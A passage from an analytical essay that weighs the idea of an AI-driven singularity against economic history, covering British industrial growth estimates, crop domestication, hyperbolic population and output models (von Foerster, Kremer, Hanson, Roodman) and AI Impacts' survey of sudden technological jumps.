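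To explain why AI does belong to it, Farrell and Shalizi draw on Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. Simon thought that people have limited minds and live in a complicated world, so they build institutions that do some of their thinking for them. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies do this by discarding most of the detail. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* paper that was a forerunner of the 2026 argument, gives prices, election results and gross domestic product (GDP) as examples of the summaries that result. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a dock strike. The price condenses what thousands of growers, shippers and buyers know, and nobody can recover the details from it.

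The missing details can matter a great deal. Nineteenth-century Chicago traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could buy it without inspecting it. Elevator owners, who bought and stored farmers' grain, found that they could raise a poor batch to a better grade by mixing in just enough good grain. Farmers suspected they were losing money but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was cheating them. Farrell and colleagues see the same weakness in the central banks that relied on a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to housing.

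A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, condenses a huge amount of writing into statistical patterns that it uses to produce new text, so someone who asks it for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Like a grading scheme, the model works best on common cases and worst on rare ones. A human official who meets an odd case may rethink the rule, but an automated system tends to apply the pattern it already has.

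The comparison is illuminating up to this point, but Farrell and colleagues go on to say that large models are not agents and that making them bigger will not make them agents. This claim is now outdated, because companies use such models as agents for long tasks. The comparison also leaves out that an AI model may be able to help design a better AI model, whereas a price cannot design a better price system. The case for an intelligence explosion rests on that difference. Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to test their account against predictions of human-level AI. Their history is a good reason to study what AI does to institutions, but it gives no estimate of how strong the feedback loop of AI improving AI might be.

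### How fast Britain industrialised

Measured in years, the industrial revolution was slow, and economic historians now think it was slower than their predecessors believed. Deane and Cole (1962), in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, found that growth sped up in the 1740s and again in the 1780s and 1790s. Wrigley reports that their figures imply an 87% rise in output per head between 1760 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts's 1985 estimates cut this to 29%. Growth per head was 0.01% a year from 1760 to 1780, 0.35% from 1780 to 1801, and 0.52% from 1801 to 1831. At 0.52% a year, output per head takes more than 130 years to double.

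Historians had not changed their estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century, so slower growth meant that Britain must have been richer at the start. By Crafts's figures, the economy of 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had estimated. Much of the growth that people had credited to the age of steam must therefore have happened earlier.

Earlier researchers had overestimated industrial growth because they gave too much weight to cotton and iron, the fastest-growing industries. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial output drew on records for only 56% of British industry. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, explain that Hoffmann filled the gap by scaling up every industry in the records, which almost doubled the weight of cotton and iron. If these two made up 20% of industry and grew by 6% a year,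 while everything else grew by 1.5%, industry as a whole would grow by 2.4%. A statistician who had records for cotton, iron and another 36% of industry, and scaled them all up, would give cotton and iron a weight of 36% and estimate growth at 3.1%. Crafts and the economic historian Knick Harley avoided this error by scaling up only the other industries.

Broadberry and colleagues then estimated output for every year from 1700 to 1870, using farm accounts, industrial records and data on services. The table gives their growth rates for Great Britain in per cent a year, calculated between ten-year averages so that one good or bad year does not distort them.

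| Period | Industry | Whole economy | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700s to 1760s | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 1760s to 1780s | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 1780s to 1800s | 2.01 | 1.65 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| 1800s to 1830s | 2.97 | 1.85 | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| 1830s to 1860s | 2.81 | 2.38 | 1.17 | 1.21 |

These figures broadly match those of Crafts and Harley, who put growth in the whole economy at 0.64% a year for 1760–80, 1.38% for 1780–1801 and 1.90% for 1801–30. Until the 1830s, most of the growth came from a rising population. Growth per head did not pass 1% a year until more than sixty years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) cites an estimate that steam added at most 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, or about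 1% over the whole seventy years.

Cotton grew much faster than the British economy as a whole. British mills used about 7 million pounds of raw cotton in 1780 and more than 50 million in 1800, so their consumption doubled about every seven years. At the rate in the table, the whole economy would take 42 years to double. Travellers could have come home with opposite accounts of the country depending on whether they saw only Manchester or only Dorset.

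Researchers still disagree about when the acceleration began, but their findings don't revive the idea of a sudden take-off. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) finds no growth in English productivity before 1600. An earlier version of the paper estimates growth of 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) finds no upward trend in output per head until the 1660s, and then two separate accelerations. Crafts later concluded that industrial productivity had grown faster than work from the 1980s implied, because more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than that work had assumed.

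The change was still large compared with what came before. Growth per head between the 1830s and the 1860s was more than five times its rate in the early eighteenth century. By Crafts's estimate, which Wrigley cites, the continental economies that followed Britain took about a third as long as it did to go from average incomes of $400 to $550 (in 1970 dollars). They could copy machines that British inventors had spent decades getting to work.

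### How long it took to domesticate crops

Some writers extend the thesis to farming, and the economist Robin Hanson treats farming and industry as successive growth modes of the world economy. If farming was a singularity, it was a very slow one. Wild wheat and barley scatter their seeds when ripe, while domesticated plants keep theirs until someone threshes them, and so need people to reproduce. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger grains appear at Near Eastern sites of 9700–8700 BCE, but that cereals which hold their seeds became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE.

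Rice domestication took longer than biology alone can explain. Someone who cuts rice with a sickle loses the loose seeds and takes home the ones that cling, so sowing the harvest should quickly produce a crop that keeps its seeds. *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River* cites simulations in which sickle harvesting completes this change within two centuries, but the archaeological remains indicate almost five thousand years. Early growers may not have saved seed from the right harvests or kept their plots away from wild rice, and with so much wild food nearby they had little reason to try harder. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* gives a figure of at least two or three millennia for wheat and barley.

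Much of the case for slow domestication rests on the proportions of seed-scattering and seed-holding plants at each site, but *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of them. Grain size is also an uncertain guide. At el-Hemmeh in Jordan, Whitlam and colleagues found that barley grains from a wild population averaged 2.40 millimetres across, almost the same as the 2.47 millimetres of the domesticated barley there more than a thousand years later. Chemical traces suggest that wetter ground accounts for some of the larger grains. Researchers who treated big grains as the first sign of domestication may therefore have dated its start too early. Even so, Whitlam and colleagues describe a long process as widely accepted, and it would have to be far shorter to fit within a lifetime.

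### Does "singularity" still mean anything?

Makrehchi denies that history contains any true singularity. Makrehchi's table of candidates includes writing, the printing press, nuclear weapons, the internet and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. Makrehchi calls such events "phase transitions", which existing states and markets eventually absorbed. But a shock that one society absorbs can destroy another. Spain's institutions survived the Columbian Exchange, while the Aztec and Inca states did not, and most of the people of the Americas died within about 150 years, largely from disease.

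Makrehchi is more persuasive about pace, and proposes five signs that AI has left the historical pattern:

- its performance stops following simple trends;
- AI systems improve themselves without human oversight;
- harm grows faster than audits and testing can reduce it;
- computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress;
- labour markets, schools and the law have months to adapt when they need years.

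Industrial Britain had decades rather than months to respond to factories. Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and Parliament provided for the first four professional factory inspectors 64 years later, in 1833. Such a slow response was workable partly because factories also took decades to spread. Farrell and colleagues point out that libel law, deposit insurance and similar protections took long, deliberate effort to create. If institutions caught up in the past because change was slow, their record is less reassuring about a change that takes five years.

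Shalizi's thesis has a different problem. It uses "singularity" so broadly that little of the claim about AI remains. People who expect an AI singularity mean that machines will do the inventing, and Christiano's takeoff has world output doubling within a single year. In the fastest period in the table, Britain's output took about 30 years to double, and people still did all the inventing. If both count as singularities, a singularity need not involve such rapid growth or machines that improve machines. Accepting every item on Shalizi's list therefore doesn't help predict whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

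Farrell answers that the depth of the change matters more than its speed. A powerful technology spreads slowly because people first have to rebuild firms, laws and habits around it, and because they fight over who will benefit, so the slowness is a sign of how much is changing. Von Neumann's use of the word "singularity" supports this reading. National averages also hide how abruptly the change could reach a particular household. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850, and the growth figures for those decades do not show what happened to them.

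This is a good defence of calling industrialisation a rupture, but speed still matters. When a trade takes sixty years to disappear, older workers can mostly keep it while their children choose something else. The handloom weavers had about thirty years, and many spent them working longer hours for falling pay. If a trade disappeared in three years, nearly everyone in it would have to find other work mid-career.

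## What long-run growth figures show about past transitions

Britain's records cover only one country over a few centuries, so to compare the rise of industry with the much earlier rise of farming, researchers have assembled estimates of world population and output over 10,000 years or more. Some think these estimates show growth speeding up more or less continuously, because larger populations and economies grow faster. Others think the world has passed through a few growth modes, each with its own steady rate, and that nearly all the acceleration came in the jumps between them.

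If growth accelerated for thousands of years, the steady growth of recent decades is the exception, and growth might accelerate again if whatever steadied it were removed. If growth instead came in modes, forecasters have only two past jumps from which to guess when a third might come and how large it would be.

### A formula with a doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate against hunger and other dangers, so the authors supposed that a larger human population might grow faster. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their model as

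d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*)

where *N* is the population, *a* is a constant, and *k* measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing by *N* gives the growth rate per person, *aN*^*k*. If *k* is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *k* is 1, twice as many people grow twice as fast. Moving every *N* to one side and integrating gives

*N*^(−*k*) = *ka*(*t*₀ − *t*)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero at the date *t*₀, so the population becomes infinite then. This happens for any *k* above 0. When *k* is 1, the solution is the hyperbola *N* = 1/(*a*(*t*₀ − *t*)), and the population doubles each time half of the years remaining until *t*₀ have passed.

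Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the model to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their result was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so it could have fallen anywhere between 2021 and 2032. The decimal .87 points to mid-November, and the authors chose the 13th because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

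As a playful aside, the paper also runs the formula backwards. This gives 200,000 people a million years ago and the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. A curve that fits two thousand years of data well can still be badly wrong outside that period.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper gave only a loose reason for the feedback. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more exact one and compared it with population estimates going back a million years. He assumed that, for most of history, people who produced more food had more surviving children, so better technology made the population larger without making it richer. He also assumed that everyone can share an idea. A thousand villages can use a better plough design as easily as one can, so a population with twice as many potential inventors should improve its technology twice as fast.

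A simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose that output is *A* × *N*^(1−*β*), where *A* is the level of technology and *β* measures how much crowding on a fixed amount of land lowers output per person. The population grows until output per person falls to the subsistence level, *y*:

*A* × *N*^(−*β*) = *y*, so *N* = (*A*/*y*)^(1/*β*)

If *β* is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology feeds about 3% more people. If technology improves at a yearly rate of *cN*, the population grows at a rate of (*c*/*β*)*N*, which is the 1960 equation with *k* equal to 1. By the 1960 fit, a world of 200 million people grows by about 0.1% a year, one of 1 billion by about 0.5%, and one of 3 billion by 1.6%.

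Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the Old World was the most densely populated, followed by the Americas, with Australia and Tasmania far behind. This fits the theory, but the Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and there are too few regions to tell the two explanations apart. Archaeologists disagree about whether a small population explains Tasmania's simple toolkit.

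### What had happened by 13 November 2026

The forecast did well for about three decades. The table compares the 1960 formula with the population in the middle of each year.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

In 1987 *Science* ran an item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to a list of follow-ups kept by the cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby. By then the feedback behind the formula had failed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to a 2020 study of long-run growth that the researcher David Roodman wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The formula required growth of 2.7% a year by 1990, but the actual rate was below 2%. Total population stayed ahead of the curve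 for so long only because it had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a hyperbolic trend than the total, which can look right for decades after the feedback has stopped.

From the 1990s the gap widened quickly. Under the formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). In October 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

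In 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall looked back on the forecast in *Science*. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), adding United Nations figures up to 2023 also weakens the link Kremer found between population size and growth. The new figures cover a tiny part of a million-year record, but they strongly influence the result because they include the largest populations ever.

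Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that Birchenall overlooks the joke. Rocha knew von Foerster and says the aim was to show that a fixed model cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The 1960 text supports this, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, mostly because parents chose smaller families.

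Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, tested a hyperbolic curve against population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and, if extended, would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which would give only 0.8 billion people today and would not reach infinity until 3130. The number of people added per year roughly quadrupled at the switch between the curves, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels.

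This finding counts against a single smooth acceleration. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, but a forecaster in 1700 who extended Yakovenko's earlier curve would have been wrong by more than a thousand years.

Yakovenko's own forecast, a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, is less convincing. To stop the population from becoming infinite, Yakovenko replaced the remaining time, *t*₀ − *t*, with √((*t*₀ − *t*)² + 32²), which never reaches zero. That expression is smallest at *t*₀, so the formula puts the peak at the old doomsday date whatever happens to births. The United Nations count is already above the predicted maximum. The World Bank figures Yakovenko used run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and were rising by about 70 million a year, so they should also have passed 8.23 billion by the end of 2026.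 Fertility has probably fallen below the level that replaces each generation, as IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports. The population will still grow for some time because so many people are of childbearing age or younger.

### Hanson's three growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) used estimates of total world output instead of population. DeLong had built most of that series by combining population estimates with the observation that people lived close to subsistence for a long time. Hanson modelled the 54 data points as three exponential growth modes that overlap during the transitions.

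| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The last row looks wrong, since the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years and factories were hardly new in 2020. It follows from the way Hanson combined the modes. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, the whole economy is

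(*x*^*p* + *y*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* equal to 1, the two outputs add up. With a very high *p*, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is larger. With *p* close to 0, the modes complement each other and growth speeds up gradually. Hanson's best fit had a *p* of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, so the transition to industry was smoother. Hanson suggests that farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming complemented each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools.

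"Smoothly" here means slowly relative to the new mode's doubling time. Hanson's formula implies that growth took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. The same stage of the industrial transition lasts about 430 years, or 68 of industry's doubling times, and would not end until the 2200s. The transition to farming was therefore more abrupt relative to its doubling time even though it took more years, which is consistent with the thousands of years it took to domesticate crops.

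Later figures also allow a test of the formula. If the world was halfway to a 6.3-year doubling time in 2020, growth should have kept rising, and output should have doubled about every 13 years after 2000. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson's modes fitted the history with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model should fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

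The paper is best known for its guess about the growth mode that might follow industry. In Hanson's preferred model, hunting grew faster than animal brains had, farming faster than hunting, and industry faster than farming, each time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. If the next mode speeds up by one of these ratios, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

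The forecast's precision comes from choosing one model. Hanson's other version adds up four exponentials, including an extra mode from 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years, and fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. In that version the industrial doubling time is 15 years, and the next doubling time would be about 2.6 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years. Across the two versions, the forecast doubling time ranges from nine days to four years. Even a four-year doubling time would mean far faster growth than the world has ever had, but it would leave much more time to respond.

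### Roodman's random histories

A smooth curve can't show shocks such as the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so Roodman built a model in which chance events push growth up or down and the effects carry forward. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when world output was $1.6 billion (4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was almost $74 trillion. In the model, the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, but less than proportionally. Roodman's estimate of *k* is about 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

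Roodman hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite growth possible rather than inevitable. In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, some histories exploded before 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE, but nearly all exploded eventually. Starting from 2019, Roodman estimated the median date of the explosion as 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way. Under this model, the chance that no explosion ever comes is 1 in 10^69.

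Such confidence comes from assuming that the model is true, and Roodman tested that assumption. He fitted the model only to data up to a given date, simulated the next period many times, and checked where the actual result fell among the simulations. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. If the model were true, results this high at any three given dates should occur about once in a thousand times. Since 1990, four results in a row have been low.

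Growth in the nineteenth century was too fast to fit the earlier trend, and recent growth has been too slow. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of more than 6% in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Roodman acknowledges that the model fails in both cases and treats the infinite forecast as a sign that economies with this kind of feedback are unstable. They could grow explosively, or collapse if growth destroys something they depend on.

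### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that these data cannot support a single hyperbolic trend. Estimates of ancient population are partly guesses, based on a few censuses, scattered archaeological remains and assumptions about how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates many of these studies use, conceded that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

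Estimates of ancient output are even less independent, because researchers mostly calculate them by multiplying population by a roughly constant income per person. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart, and they would be the same whether growth jumped in 7000 BCE or rose a little every century.

Garfinkel also objected that a rising trend over the whole of history does not show that growth was rising within each era. Suppose that population grew by 0.05% a year throughout the farming era and by 1% a year after 1800. Populations were larger after 1800, so a statistician would find a strong positive link between population size and growth, even though size had no effect on growth within either era. Archaeologists' population estimates, based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, also suggest that growth sped up separately in several regions when farming arrived.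 Garfinkel concluded that industrialisation looks like a distinct change, and thought that earlier growth most likely was irregular and stayed below some rough upper limit.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate had been proportional to the size of the economy, which means a *k* of 1. But any *k* above 0 implies infinite output at a finite date, and evidence against a *k* of 1 is not evidence against a smaller positive value such as 0.55.

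Roodman's other reply concerned statistical method. Any curve fits history if the errors can be whatever the curve leaves unexplained. To compare two curves, a researcher has to say what the errors should look like, for example that they should not all fall on the same side of the curve for a century. An S-shaped curve that flattens in 1950 would fail this test, because every later population figure would be above it. Kremer had checked the errors in this way, so in Roodman's view Garfinkel was too quick to say that Kremer's result showed only that growth had gone up.

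Roodman is right about method, but a better test cannot make up for poor data, and Roodman's own test showed a break in the nineteenth century. The two ended up close to agreement. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all the episodes may be over, but denied that this rules out an explosion. If each of Hanson's modes is a hundred times faster than the last, the mode after next would double the economy in less than six hours, and the sequence would approach infinity almost as a hyperbola does.

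The two readings are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because steady growth in one part of an economy can look like a jump in the total. Suppose that 1% of an economy doubles every two years while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total growth starts at 3.4% and reaches about 7% after eight years and about 15% after twelve, although each part keeps growing at the same rate. Hanson found a possible historical example in scientific journals. Their number has doubled roughly every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

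### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's loop depends on every step: more people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food and goods, and the extra food and goods support more people. The last step failed in the twentieth century, when higher income, which had once meant more surviving children, usually came with smaller families. As countries became richer, death rates fell first, which is why population growth peaked in the 1960s. Then couples began to have fewer children because more of their children survived, schooling made each child more expensive, women had more education and better-paid work, and contraception became reliable and cheap.

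Von Foerster and colleagues described the population as a single player in a game against nature. Cohen criticizes their forecast for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. A feedback loop that had lasted for centuries, and perhaps much longer, ended through hundreds of millions of private decisions, without war, famine or a shortage of land.

Output kept growing after the loop broke. The number of researchers kept rising as a larger share of people went to university and into research, and poorer countries such as China adopted technology that already existed elsewhere. Both sources of growth are limited, because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100% and a country that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Neither restores the old feedback, because extra output still does not produce extra people. World output has therefore grown at a fairly steady rate for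 decades instead of accelerating as hyperbolic growth would.

### Could AI workers restore the loop?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that AI could replace the broken link. If computers can do research, a richer economy can add researchers by buying more computers, without more births. The loop would then run from ideas to output to AI workers and back to ideas.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, developed the argument in a 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, defined as world output rising by 30% or more a year. In a standard growth model with a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last because the workers already have plenty. If machines account for a third of production, doubling their number raises output by only about 26%. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles output, and the economy can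 invest the extra output in more machines. That alone would keep the growth rate constant. If the AI workers also improve technology, each new machine produces more than the last, and growth accelerates as it did in Kremer's model.

The restored loop could run much faster than the original. At the record growth rate of 1968, the human population would take 33 years to double, and each new person needs about two decades of care and schooling before contributing to research. A trained AI system can start work as soon as someone copies it onto an available computer, so the delays come from building chips, power stations and factories.

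Historical data support only part of this argument. They are consistent with more people leading to more innovation, and they clearly show that growth stopped accelerating around the time births stopped rising with income. They cannot show that an AI system is a good substitute for a person. If AI does nine-tenths of the work needed for new technology but the rest still needs human specialists, the number of specialists will limit progress much as before. New ideas may also become so much harder to find that extra AI researchers only keep progress at its present rate. Roodman notes, for example, that each improvement in computer chips costs more than the last.

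### What two transitions can establish

Growth in world output has sped up enormously since 10,000 BCE, and even very large errors in the ancient data would not change that. Someone who claimed before farming, or before industry, that the economy could never grow much faster would have been wrong. This is a good reason to take the possibility of another large acceleration seriously, but it gives little guidance about when one would happen.

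Suppose that farming and industry were the only two jumps in the last 12,000 years. That is one jump every 6,000 years, or less than a 2% chance per century. Hanson measured time in doublings of the economy instead of years. By that measure, hunting lasted about 9 doublings and farming fewer than 8, while industry had already lasted more than 9 by 2000, so the next jump would have been due in 1976 or 1996. A third jump is therefore either very unlikely this century or already overdue, depending on the measure, and two jumps are too few to show which measure is right.

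There is somewhat more evidence about farming than about industry. People independently began to farm in at least half a dozen regions, including the Near East, China and Mexico, so farming was probably not a fluke. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and spread from there. Nobody can tell from a single case whether it was bound to happen once the world economy reached a certain size or might have come a thousand years later.

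The mechanism behind past growth is the most useful part of this history for understanding AI. Growth could accelerate as long as extra output led to more inventors, and it stopped accelerating when extra output no longer had that effect. Even without reliable estimates of ancient populations, researchers can study whether AI restores this link by measuring how much research AI systems do and how much faster technology improves as a result.

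## How often single technologies have improved in sudden jumps

Individual technologies offer many more cases to learn from than the world economy's two great transitions. Researchers at AI Impacts spent several years looking for inventions that brought many years' worth of progress in one step, because they wanted to know how likely AI is to do the same. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing. (The project's final statistics count 38.)

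### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible sudden jumps from friends, readers, a public bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers then looked for measures with long enough records. They set many suggestions aside for lack of data and left about fifty unexamined or unfinished.

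For each new record, the group worked out how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach it and subtracted the time that had passed. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. The group called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

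When earlier records are few or erratic, almost any new record will differ from what they would predict. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and the group called the jumps that did "robust".

### The ten largest clear cases

The search found 63 events that moved at least one trend ahead by ten years or more. Ten were large and robust. Five were moderate and robust: the iron-hulled warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 jet (1956), pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). The other 48 departed from trends that were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

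The table lists the ten large cases. AI Impacts measured seven against a straight line and three (the pyramid, the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons) against an exponential curve. The last column applies an exponential curve to AI Impacts' data for all ten.

| Event | What improved | AI Impacts' figure (years) | With an exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | 8,510 | 8,510 |
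| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 416 | 416 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 203 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any object | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | 132 | 54 |
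| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 6,802 | 6,802 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 524 | 28 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | 33 |

The transatlantic telegraph shows how such numbers are calculated. Until 1858 messages crossed the Atlantic by ship. The record average speed for a crossing rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, or 0.2113 knots a year, and a crossing at the record speed took about nine days. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took 16 hours to send over the new telegraph cable, which is about six words an hour. At that rate, a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts chose, would have taken about four hours, equivalent to crossing the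 Atlantic at roughly 455 knots.

(455 − 14.15) / 0.2113 ≈ 2,086 years

Subtracting the two years since the last steamship record leaves a jump of about 2,085 years. But if ship speeds were growing exponentially, at 1.7% a year, a 32-fold increase would take about 205 years, which reduces the jump to 203 years.

The cable was much less useful than either number suggests. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the cable also failed completely after six weeks. Eight years passed before a lasting one replaced it.

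The *Great Eastern*, which laid the 1866 cable, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go, and it lost money for years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) notes that no ship exceeded its length for 41 years or its gross tonnage for 43. Shipbuilding had sped up, so other ships caught up in about four decades instead of the four centuries expected from the old trend.

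The figure for the Pyramid of Djoser depends on very few earlier buildings. In the group's data, the record height rose from 5 metres around 10,000 BCE to 13 metres around 4000 BCE, and the pyramid reached 62.5 metres. Grace suspects that the 13-metre structure, a Mesopotamian ziggurat, supported a temple of about the same height. If the record was 26 metres, the jump falls from 8,510 years to about 1,800, which is still very large. Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

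In 1918, Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), its shells reached an altitude of 42.3 kilometres, compared with the previous record of about 17 kilometres, set by a German naval gun in 1914. The Paris Gun was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but was not worth building until the army wanted to frighten Parisians.

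### How the trend line and the measurement affect the result

With an exponential trend, five of the ten jumps fall below a century. The choice between trends was sometimes very close. For the Paris Gun, the researchers gave the straight line a weight of 52% and the exponential 48%, and the gun would have counted as a moderate jump if they had slightly favored the exponential. All ten jumps still exceed ten years, so the finding that such jumps happen does not depend on this choice.

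Royal Navy ships are a harder case because the number of jumps depends on the trend assumed. When AI Impacts extended linear or exponential trends, it found eleven jumps of more than ten years in the ships' tonnage between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. When it fitted a hyperbola instead, it found none of these jumps. However, that hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1860 can't be more than nine years ahead of it, whatever its size. Even the *Great Eastern* is only 11 years ahead. The hyperbola therefore removes the late jumps almost automatically, and it failed to predict later ship sizes. AI Impacts also says it doesn't know why ship size should follow a hyperbola.

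Whether a technology appears to have improved in a sudden jump depends partly on what is measured. Short messages across the Atlantic sped up abruptly, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate in a combined measure of how much information cables and other links could carry and how far. The record altitude for any object jumped six times, while the human record jumped by more than ten years of progress only once, with Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight in 1961, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022). Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than TNT by weight, but Grace found no clear evidence that they were cheaper for the same explosive power.

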